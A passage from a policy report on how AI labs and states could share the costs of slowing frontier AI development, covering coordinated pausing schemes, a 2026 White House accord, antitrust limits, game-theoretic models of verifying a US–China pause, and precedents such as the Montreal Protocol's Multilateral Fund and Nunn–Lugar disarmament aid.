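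Matching offers work better when labs can contribute a little at a time. In the two-lab example, spending 6 on safety is worth 4 to each lab, so each unit spent gives each lab two-thirds of a unit in benefits. If B promises to add half a unit for every unit A spends, each unit A spends gives it 1.5 × 2/3 = 1 in benefits, which just covers its cost. Any more generous match makes A want to spend. B gains too, since at the half-unit rate it pays 0.5 and gets 1. Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors' safeguards resembles such an offer, and both depend on knowing what rivals are doing.

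Independent risk assessments could supply some of that information. AI Futures Project thinks labs might be able to slow down gradually if they all trusted the same assessors. It also warns that this arrangement would be very fragile, because one frontier company could restart the race by leaving. A refund clause can release the other companies from their promises, but it can't give back the time they lost while that company was preparing to leave.

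### Pausing when a model fails a test

A pledge could also depend on evidence of danger. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe a scheme with five steps:

1. Labs or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and stops publishing related research.
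3. The other labs learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer and auditors investigate the danger and add safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Each lab bears the losses from its own pause, so the labs don't pay each other. A lab that paused alone could lose billions of dollars in revenue and its place in the market, but under the scheme its closest competitors stop too. Because one lab's failure interrupts everyone's work, all the labs have a reason to share safety findings, much as they would under shared liability.

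Alaga and Schuett compare four ways to organise this:

| Version | Who checks that labs pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The public and whistleblowers | Labs can ignore the pressure |
| Contract between labs | The other labs | Antitrust risk; a lab may prefer to pay the fine |
| One auditor for all labs | The auditor | Gives one organisation great power |
| Law | A regulator | Slow to pass; companies may weaken it by lobbying |

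"Coordinated Pausing" favours a single auditor in the short run and a law eventually. With one auditor, all labs face the same tests and thresholds and don't have to negotiate with each other. If several auditors used different tests, a lagging lab might try to trigger a pause so that it could catch up. The leading lab could also abuse the scheme by reporting a false alarm to delay its rivals.

Labs might also train their models to pass the tests without making them safer, though secret test questions would make this harder. More basically, labs could keep improving their algorithms during a pause and then make a sudden leap when it ended, so the rules would have to cover research as well as large training runs. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that the benefits they expect rest on plausible reasoning, because nobody had tried the scheme. However, they cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93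 percent agreed with the general idea that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

### The White House accord

So far, the labs have accepted something much weaker, the voluntary, one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it at a White House meeting on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

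Each company promised four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports.

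The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, but the accord doesn't name a shared auditor or a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted, so each company can choose its own. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no limits on how fast the companies develop AI. Its text leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law.

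Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speed as before. Audits could still reduce risk by improving safety work, but the labs in the model again use part of the improvement to go faster. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe at the old speed would fall from 75 to 63 percent. The labs would then raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their compute, which would bring the risk back up to 66 percent. A law making the four layers compulsory would not change this, since each lab could still choose its own speed.

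Gan's model doesn't measure how well the audits would work. They could be valuable if they caught a dangerous model before its release, and a government that later wanted to limit speed would need auditors who already knew the companies. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so a lab may learn little about whether its rivals are keeping their promises.

### The antitrust obstacle

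A promise to limit speed would also be legally riskier than a promise to run audits. Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit companies from making agreements that unduly restrict competition. Customers could see an agreement to delay better models as an agreement to supply less. Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may not accept public benefit as a defence for an agreement they find harmful to competition.

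Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let the labs discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work didn't need to wait for one. On 18 September 2026, before the White House meeting, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

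The lawsuit shows that even public statements can bring legal costs, which gives company lawyers a reason to advise silence. It doesn't show that the labs broke the law. The disagreement between Amodei and Altman may be partly about what they want to do. Labs can probably exchange warnings about a dangerous flaw without a waiver, but agreeing on when to release their next models would be much riskier legally.

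For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists about a waiver. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be quicker to issue and easier to withdraw, but it might not stop private customers from suing.

To reduce the risk, Alaga and Schuett suggest that each lab make its own commitment without discussing it with the others, and that an independent auditor pass on any warnings. They also suggest that labs avoid agreements on prices or output, and not retaliate against companies that stay out. Ruling out retaliation limits the sanctions that labs could use to enforce a pledge among themselves. Separate commitments are also weaker than a threshold pledge, because a lab that can't talk to its rivals is less sure that they will act.

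Joint funding of published safety research, common testing standards and donations to the public look among the safest ways to share costs under antitrust law. None of these requires labs to discuss prices or release dates. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are probably riskier if a failed test obliges everyone to pause. Direct agreements to slow down, pool profits or own shares in each other are riskier still. A government-imposed levy or limit on development speed largely avoids the antitrust problem, because each lab is obeying the law instead of making a deal with its competitors. American labs can generally lobby for such a law together, even if they could not lawfully agree on the same limit in private.

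## Paying for verification between states

A government can order its own labs to slow down and send inspectors to check that they do. Nobody can give such orders to both the United States and China, so if the two countries agreed to slow down, each would want proof that the other was complying. They would also have to agree on who pays for this verification.

### What inspectors would have to check

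Most verification proposals start with chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two reasons: frontier AI needs huge amounts of compute, and large data centres are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the work into monitoring known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones.

At a known data centre, inspectors could check each chip's unique identifier against a list. They could also compare the site's electricity use with what the declared chips should draw, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests. A large mismatch might mean the site contains undeclared chips.

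Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to find this out: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept network traffic, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would make countries switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

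Network taps, which intercept traffic, need not reveal a lab's data. A tap can record the time of each message and a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents. If an inspector later questions a message, the owner must feed the original data into a secure computer, which checks whether the data matches the hash and fits what the owner declared.

New chips are relatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. If the chips contained security features, inspectors would have to check those too. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest thoroughly testing a random sample of perhaps one device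 in 1,000. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one.

Hidden chips are the hardest part of verification. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located only 15 percent of the total in its survey of large data centres. Satellites can reliably spot a site that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. As algorithms improve, a developer may need fewer chips to build a dangerous model. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement costs to rise as more actors become able to break the rules, and they expect the search for hidden sites to fail first.

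### What it might cost

The most detailed public estimates are for network taps and come from *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a 2026 research note in the nacicankaya newsletter. The last column applies the note's percentages to Colossus 1, an xAI data centre that cost about $9.3 billion.

| Traffic the taps record | Share of the data centre's cost | Cost at Colossus 1 |
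|---|---|---|
| Between the site and the outside world | About 0.01% or less | $885,000 |
| Between chips and storage | 0.3–0.5% | $28–47 million |
| Between chips, over optical links | 0.2–1.5% | $19–140 million |

The $885,000 would buy about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each. It allows for 100 times the traffic expected in the note but covers only materials. Taps between chips are more expensive because the traffic is much heavier, and inspectors would probably have to sample it. These taps would also miss traffic that stays on copper cables inside a rack.

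At these rates, a country with $100 billion worth of data centres would pay $0.5 billion to $2 billion for all three kinds of tap. Inspectors, physical security and the secure computers that analyse the evidence would cost extra. If neither country trusted the other's security chips, each device could carry one from each country, which could raise the cost further. Aarne and Petrie give an illustrative example, not an estimate, in which overhead rises from 5 to 10 percent of a chip's cost, adding $5 billion for every $100 billion spent on chips.

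Human inspectors could start sooner. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's labs, with read-only access to code, messages and records of compute use. The paper calls this low-cost but doesn't give a figure. If the two countries employed 1,000 inspectors at $300,000 a year each, they would cost $300 million annually, about 3 percent of the price of Colossus 1.

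Much of the verification hardware is still at an early stage. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system on one rack of chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could probably do so after about five years of serious effort. They wrote that some agreements would need "major investments" in equipment.

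Two states could share this development cost even before they agree on any limits, because a good network tap design works in both countries. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government and industry form a consortium to build prototypes, run prize competitions with philanthropic money, and build a data centre that outsiders can fully verify.

### How much monitoring would deter cheating?

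Even cheap monitoring is wasted if it doesn't change what countries do. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement between a leading country and a follower to pause their AI programmes. The game has four steps:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both countries race.
2. If the follower accepts, each country pays its share of the monitoring in advance. A country's bill is m times its unit cost, η.
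3. Each country decides whether to pause or secretly advance.
4. If only one cheats, the other has a limited time, the response window w, to discover this and restart its own programme. If it succeeds, the two countries race. If not, the cheat gets away with it.

The level m is the average number of findings per month that the system would produce while one country was cheating. At m = 0.1, for example, an inspector would take ten months on average to discover the cheating.

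In the baseline example, surviving is worth 1 to each country and full control over advanced AI is worth another 4. Each expects to get half of that control if both pause or both race. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

| What a country gets if… | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
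| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It cheats and the other never responds | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| It keeps pausing while the other cheats | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each country therefore gains 1.5 more when both cooperate than when both race, before subtracting the cost of monitoring. Without monitoring, however, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

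Monitoring adds a risk of being caught. A cheat escapes detection during the response window with probability e^(−mw). If it escapes, it gets 3.2, and if not, it is back in a race worth 1.0. This gamble is no better than the 2.5 from honest cooperation if the chance of escape is at most 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent. The compliance condition is therefore

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383.

With a response window of 12 months, the countries need at least 0.032 findings a month.

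The participation condition sets an upper limit. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from cooperating, so

m ≤ (gain from cooperation) / (unit cost of monitoring).

If the two countries have different limits, the lower one applies, because either can refuse the deal. In the baseline, both have a unit cost of 27, which gives a limit of 1.5/27 = 0.056. This is above the 0.032 needed, so the agreement can begin. Each country pays 0.86 for monitoring and keeps the remaining 0.64 of its gain of 1.5.

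Monitoring that would catch only 32 percent of cheats in time is enough to deter cheating, because a country that cheats gives up a valuable agreement for an uncertain gain. But a government might not accept a 68 percent chance that a rival's attempt to cheat would succeed. By Gan's formula, cutting that chance to 10 percent would take 0.19 findings a month. Each country would then pay about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

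Deterrence also depends on a believable threat to resume racing. The threat is believable in the baseline because a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by continuing to wait.

Even then, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. If each expects the other to cheat after signing, both will cheat. Each would then get 1.0 minus the 0.86 already paid for monitoring, which is worse than having no agreement. Paying for verification makes cooperation possible, but each country still has to believe that the other will cooperate.

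### Why the deal can expire

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. The later the follower cheats, the more compute it has, so it catches up with the leader faster and the leader has less time to respond.

Gan starts with a follower that is six months behind and would need 12 months to overtake a leader that stopped. Catching up takes longer than the original gap because the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas and has less left to copy as it gets closer. The table covers a planned 36-month pause.

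| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Each country's bill | Can the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | No |

The bill reaches 1.5, the entire gain from cooperation, at month 18.9. By then the window has shrunk to 6.9 months, whereas the pause in Plan A is supposed to last five years.

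If the unit cost is halved to 13.5, the agreement holds through month 31.8. After that, the pause would end before a cheating country could catch up, so the game no longer applies. If the unit cost is doubled to 54, the agreement never starts, because each country would have to pay 1.72 to protect a gain of 1.5.

A faster response helps too. If restarting takes two months instead of being immediate, the last date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9. The countries could also commit to doing the same amount of safety research during the pause. Gan estimates that this would make cooperation safer, raise its value to each country by about 0.1 and extend the agreement to month 25.5. But this commitment would also need verifying, and the benefit disappears if verification raises the unit cost of monitoring from 27 to more than about 34.

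Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement could not start at the baseline cost but could start at half that cost.

Gan chose the payoffs and the unit cost for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The catastrophe risks in the game are also lower than those in the takeoff scenario used for the rest of the model, where a race carries an 80 percent risk. With that scenario's risks, racing would be so dangerous that the leader would keep waiting even if its rival cheated. Its threat to race would become believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In the game, any overtaking of the paused leader is also decisive, although in the takeoff scenario the leader would still reach the final milestone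 first. The more reliable finding is that a pause needs more monitoring as compute grows, even if the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

### When one country's bill is bigger

Gan's example gives both countries the same unit cost. In practice, one country might have more sites to inspect or older chips that need extra equipment. The following calculation is original to this report. It uses the paper's formulas and keeps the baseline payoffs, but sets the unit cost at 13.5 for country A and 54 for country B.

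| | Country A | Country B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from cooperation | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Unit cost of monitoring | 13.5 | 54 | 67.5 |
| Most monitoring worth accepting | 0.111 | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| Bill for the 0.032 needed at the start | 0.43 | 1.72 | 2.15 |

If each country pays its own verification costs, B accepts at most 0.028 findings a month, which is less than the 0.032 needed to deter cheating. The deal therefore fails, even though the two countries together would gain 3.0 from spending 2.15.

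A transfer from A to B can make the agreement workable. B needs at least 0.22 to join, and A can afford up to 1.07. If they split the total bill equally, A pays B 0.65 in advance and each gains 0.42. The limit on monitoring becomes 3/67.5 = 0.044, so the agreement can start. It lasts until the response window shrinks to 0.383/0.044 = 8.6 months, at about month 12. By then the combined bill has risen to 3.0, and no division of it would satisfy both countries.

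The transfer makes B willing to join, but it doesn't change B's temptation to cheat, because B has the money whether it complies or not. The compliance condition still depends on the monitoring that the money buys.

Cost-sharing helps in this game by correcting an unequal burden, so pooling doesn't change the limit for two identical countries. If both have a unit cost of 27, the combined limit is 3/54 = 0.056, the same as each country's own limit of 1.5/27. They would instead need cheaper monitoring, perhaps from joint research on the equipment.

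Pooling helps less when the countries differ in what they would win. Suppose both have a unit cost of 27 again, but the leader expects 60 percent of the control instead of half. The follower then gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat. Gan finds that the agreement could last only until month 2.9. By the same formulas, pooling would extend it to about month 6. That is still far short of month 18.9, because a transfer made in advance can't remove the follower's extra temptation to cheat.

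State A would also have to know state B's real costs, which B has a reason to exaggerate, but an outside auditor could check the price of inspection equipment. Governments have made comparable payments before, as when the United States helped pay to dismantle former Soviet weapons.

### How nuclear safeguards are funded

The member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have long shared the cost of its safeguards, which are the inspections, records and surveillance it uses to verify that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. All member states contribute to the agency's regular budget, which pays for most of this work.

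The IAEA's statute requires members to divide the budget according to the principles behind the United Nations scale of assessments. That scale depends mainly on national income, with reductions for countries that have low income per person or heavy debts. A country's share therefore reflects its ability to pay rather than the number of reactors inspectors must visit. The United States, the largest contributor, pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget.

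Under an arrangement known as shielding, poorer members paid less than their normal share of safeguards costs, and richer members made up the difference. Members later agreed to phase out much of this relief.

States also pay many of their own compliance costs, such as keeping records and hosting inspectors. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the agency reimburses only extraordinary expenses that result from its own requests and that it agreed in advance to cover. An AI agreement that copied this rule would pool the inspectors' salaries but could leave country B to pay most of its larger bill. The agreement would need a separate fund for equipment inside data centres.

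Nuclear safeguards cost little by the standards of AI. They took roughly €150 million a year from the IAEA's regular budget in the early 2020s, less than 2 percent of the price of Colossus 1. Even so, money has been tight since the mid-1980s, because members have mostly refused to let the budget grow much faster than inflation while the amount of nuclear material under safeguards has increased. The agency relies on voluntary contributions to fill gaps, and late payments by large members have left it short of cash. Monitoring Iran's commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal cost about €9.2 million a year, and even that depended partly on voluntary contributions.

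A budget that barely grows would be a more serious problem for an AI pause. In Gan's baseline, the monitoring needed rises by about 40 percent in the first year and by nearly 70 percent in 18 months. If the countries froze the budget at the level needed at the start, deterrence would begin to fail almost immediately. They could avoid this by paying for the whole pause in advance, or by putting later payments in escrow so that neither country could withhold them during a dispute.

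### Secrets that money cannot buy back

Gan's unit cost includes the resources used for monitoring but not the harm from revealing secrets. Harack and colleagues call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that proves compliance may also make a country less secure.

Suppose that, in the baseline, each country also loses 0.5 from exposed secrets as soon as monitoring begins, whether or not it complies. The gain left to pay for monitoring falls from 1.5 to 1.0, and the agreement lasts less than six months instead of almost 19. If the loss were above 0.64, the agreement could not start. A payment from one country to the other would not help, because both have lost the same amount and neither can undo the exposure.

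Leaks could also weaken deterrence. In Gan's model, a follower that copies the leader's ideas more quickly catches up sooner, which shortens the response window. Inspections that spread training methods would therefore increase the monitoring needed and reduce what the leader is willing to pay for it.

Choussat and Khoja accept that their inspectors would see a rival's trade secrets, but argue that this would change little because staff move between labs, companies publish research, and foreign spies can already steal much of the rest. That may be true of ideas that circulate widely. But a spy has to find the right file without getting caught, whereas an inspector would have permission to search the whole code repository. Many governments would also refuse such access to classified military work, even if commercial labs accepted it.

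More limited inspections would expose less. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors visit only the largest clusters and check a few randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering. Harack and colleagues propose a jointly verified data centre that could test a country's claims without showing the other side the underlying data. Both ideas depend on equipment that rivals would trust. Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably evade the chip-based and external monitoring systems until researchers make substantial progress on them. For now, the methods closest to ready, such as placing inspectors inside labs, are also among those that reveal the most.

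## Earlier agreements that paid states for restraint

In theory, a transfer from one country to another can save an agreement that would otherwise fail because their costs differ. Three earlier agreements tested this on a large scale. Since 1991, rich countries have paid poorer ones to give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The United States spent two decades paying to dismantle Soviet weapons. In 1994, it promised North Korea two nuclear reactors, to be paid for mostly by South Korea and Japan, in return for freezing its nuclear programme.

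### The Multilateral Fund

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required developed countries to cut them. It let developing countries use more during a grace period, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) explains. China and India still stayed out because they planned to make millions of cheap refrigerators and saw no reason to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

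The fund pays incremental costs, meaning the extra costs a party bears because it joins an agreement. If a factory was about to spend $2 million on a new production line and the ozone-safe version costs $2.6 million, the incremental cost is $0.6 million. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, the treaty text on financing, provides for meeting "all agreed incremental costs" and requires the money to be additional to other aid. The requirement for additional money was contentious. During the negotiations, one delegation wanted to use existing World Bank money, according to the Ozone Secretariat's record.

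Donors divide the bill using the United Nations scale of assessments, which also underlies the budget for nuclear safeguards, but no donor pays more than 22 percent. The United States pays the maximum, and the others split the remaining 78 percent in proportion to their UN shares, which add up to about 42.8 percent. Japan's UN share is 6.93 percent, so it owes 78 × 6.93 / 42.8 = 12.6 percent of the fund. The Ozone Secretariat's *Scale of assessments, rates of exchange and average inflation rates* (2026) shows that Germany owes 10.4 percent by the same formula. China pays about 20 percent of the UN's regular budget but counts as a developing country under the treaty, so it receives money from the fund. The United States has proposed reclassifying China.

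The Multilateral Fund gets a new budget every three years:

| Period | Budget | Period | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | $160 million | 2009–2011 | $490 million |
| 1994–1996 | $510 million | 2012–2014 | $450 million |
| 1997–1999 | $540 million | 2015–2017 | $507.5 million |
| 2000–2002 | $475.7 million | 2018–2020 | $540 million |
| 2003–2005 | $573 million | 2021–2023 | $540 million |
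| 2006–2008 | $470 million | 2024–2026 | $965 million |

The latest round was harder to negotiate. An expert panel initially estimated that developing countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027–2029. Donors objected that the previous round had given countries far more than they needed. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) instead called leaving the money unspent a missed opportunity. In November 2026 governments settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from the previous round, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*.

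Much of the money now goes towards replacing hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which took over from earlier refrigerants and don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Under the Multilateral Fund's (2025) rules, a large factory that makes household refrigerators can normally get at most $13.76 for each kilogram of HFCs it stops using, so one that uses 100 tonnes a year could get up to about $1.4 million. When a chemical plant closes, the fund can compensate the owner for lost profits and the workers for lost jobs. Factories built after a cut-off date, 1 January 2020 for many countries, get nothing. Without that rule, a company could build a polluting factory just to collect money for converting it.

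By 2025 donors had pledged $5.1 billion and the fund had disbursed $3.9 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. Its projects had phased out 510,094 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by how much damage each one does, so the fund disbursed less than $8 per weighted kilogram. The world has phased out 99.5 percent of these substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

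These agreements have had some failures. China received money to stop making CFCs and reported that it had done so by 2010. A few years later, monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan detected new emissions of CFC-11 from eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and the emissions fell, but scientists had taken years to notice the problem and trace it.

### When a payment brings in more countries

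The economist Scott Barrett's theory of self-enforcing treaties helps explain why this arrangement attracted nearly every country. No world government can force a state to join a treaty or comply with it, so staying in has to be each member's best choice.

Suppose ten identical countries can each adopt a measure that costs 5, and each adoption is worth 2 to every country. If all ten adopt, each gets 20 − 5 = 15. Now suppose only three have signed a treaty, and they will keep adopting the measure only while doing so benefits them as a group. Each member gets 6 − 5 = 1, and each outsider gets 6 at no cost. The three stay together because if one left, the other two would each get 4 − 5 = −1 by continuing, so they would stop, and the country that left would get 0 instead of 1. A fourth country would get 8 − 5 = 3 by joining, compared with 6 outside, so the treaty stays at three members.

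The three members could offer the fourth country 3 to join. Each would pay 1 and end up with 8 − 5 − 1 = 2. But any of them could then leave and get 6, because the remaining three would still adopt. Payments between identical countries tend to fail like this because a payer would rather be an outsider.

Payments for restraint work better when payers and recipients differ. Suppose three rich countries have already adopted a measure in their own interest, and each gains 2 when a poor country does the same. The poor country would lose 5 by adopting. The rich countries together gain 6, so they can pay it 5, or 1.67 each. If one refused to contribute, the other two would be paying 5 for a gain of 4, so they would stop, and the country that refused would be 0.33 worse off. None of the rich countries can claim to need payment, since everyone knows they have already adopted. If each gained 3 instead,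 two donors would keep paying without the third, so donors would start to free-ride. A fixed scale of contributions reduces this problem, although a donor can still refuse to pay.

Dong surveyed the theoretical literature in *Cooperation among Asymmetric Countries* and found the same pattern: payments do little to help similar countries cooperate but often help unequal ones. Without payments, differences between countries hardly affect how many cooperate in the model of *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*.

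The ozone treaty fits the unequal case well. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that, even if other countries did nothing, cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes. A ban on CFCs would create a market for these, so some firms that might have fought the treaty ended up supporting it.

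Barrett gives a lot of the credit to trade restrictions. The protocol bars members from trading CFCs, and some products that contain them, with non-members. In the example with ten identical countries, joining costs a country 3 compared with staying outside. Suppose an outsider loses 0.5 for every member that stops trading with it. With five members, an outsider loses 2.5, so it stays out. With seven, it loses 3.5, so it joins, and the remaining countries follow. Payments can bring membership up to this tipping point, after which the threat of losing trade brings in the rest at no cost to donors.

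A threat to restrict trade has to be credible, and members will hesitate to carry it out if doing so would hurt them more than the outsider. Trade restrictions can also punish members that break the rules. In 2025 governments used this sanction for the first time, suspending North Korea's right to trade in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), another group of ozone-depleting chemicals.

### Credits that encouraged pollution

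Payments for restraint can backfire, as they did in carbon markets. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, which traps thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a factory in a developing country could earn carbon credits by burning this gas and sell them to companies and governments in richer countries.

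Credit prices made destroying HFC-23 very profitable. Producing a tonne of the refrigerant HCFC-22 could create about 30 kilograms of HFC-23. Kyoto's rules counted each kilogram as 11.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so burning the gas earned about 350 credits. At €10 each, they were worth €3,500, more than the refrigerant itself. The legal scholar Michael Wara calculated in 2007 that destroying the gas at all the eligible factories would cost less than €100 million, while the credits would sell for about €4.7 billion by 2012.

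Factories therefore had a reason to keep producing waste. The rules capped credits at each factory's earlier output and waste rate, but that still rewarded a factory for staying close to the cap. In 2011, the researcher Lambert Schneider found that some factories had produced more HFC-23 when they could claim credits for it than when they could not. The European Union, the main buyer, banned the credits from its carbon market in 2013.

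The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund now covers the incremental costs of controlling HFC-23. A factory that gets back only what it spent on destroying the gas has no reason to make more of it. But the treaty's members are still trying to explain why atmospheric measurements imply higher HFC-23 emissions than countries report.

Payments to AI developers could go wrong in the same way. If a government paid labs for every dangerous training run they cancelled, the labs would soon plan more such runs. Paying the documented cost of a safeguard is safer, provided the payer can check both the cost and the result.

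### Dismantling Soviet weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus inherited the world's third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear arsenals. Russia had most of the remaining weapons and little money to guard or dismantle them. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Defense Department spend $400 million on the problem, and this effort became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme.

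Congress decided each year how much to provide, with no formula for dividing the cost. For 2013 the Obama administration requested about $880 million for all such work in the former Soviet Union, including $519 million for the Defense Department's programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. Other countries joined in later. In 2002 the G8 group of large economies set a target of $20 billion over ten years for similar projects, with half to come from the United States.

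The Defense Department supplied much of the help as equipment and services, often through American contractors, rather than as cash. This made it harder for officials to steal the money, and it gave American companies a stake in the programme. The DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), published by the Pentagon agency that ran the programme, counted the results:

| | Around 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 |
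|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | 13,300 | 7,616 (deactivated) |
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles | 1,473 | 926 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 48 | 33 |

American money didn't cause all of these reductions. Russia had promised to cut its arsenal under arms control treaties, and many of the weapons were near the end of their service lives. The money probably made the work faster and safer. It also helped persuade the governments of Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to give up their weapons altogether.

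The United States, the European Union, Japan and others also paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, mainly through a centre in Moscow that opened in 1994. They feared that unpaid scientists would sell their skills abroad. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that about a fifth would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those with Western grants were less willing to go. However, in 2007 the US Government Accountability Office examined 97 projects in a related programme and found that more than half of the scientists involved did not claim any experience with weapons.

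Early in George W. Bush's presidency, some Republicans raised a more basic objection, that Russia was spending heavily on modernising its arsenal and could afford to dismantle its old weapons itself. Congress cut the funding in 2002 and later restored it (Dvorkin 2015). It is hard to prevent aid from freeing up money for weapons in this way, since a dollar that Russia didn't have to spend on scrapping an old submarine was available for building a new missile.

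In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement (WAMC, *Russia To Go It Alone On Nuke Disarmament*, 2012). Oil and gas had made it much richer by then, and it resented being treated as an aid recipient and disliked terms that protected American contractors from liability. A narrower arrangement replaced the agreement in 2013, but at the end of 2014, after annexing Crimea, Russia ended almost all of the remaining work. It also left the science centre, which moved to Kazakhstan. The payments mattered to Russia only while it was poor, but its withdrawal did not undo the destruction of submarines and missiles already completed.

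### Two reactors for North Korea

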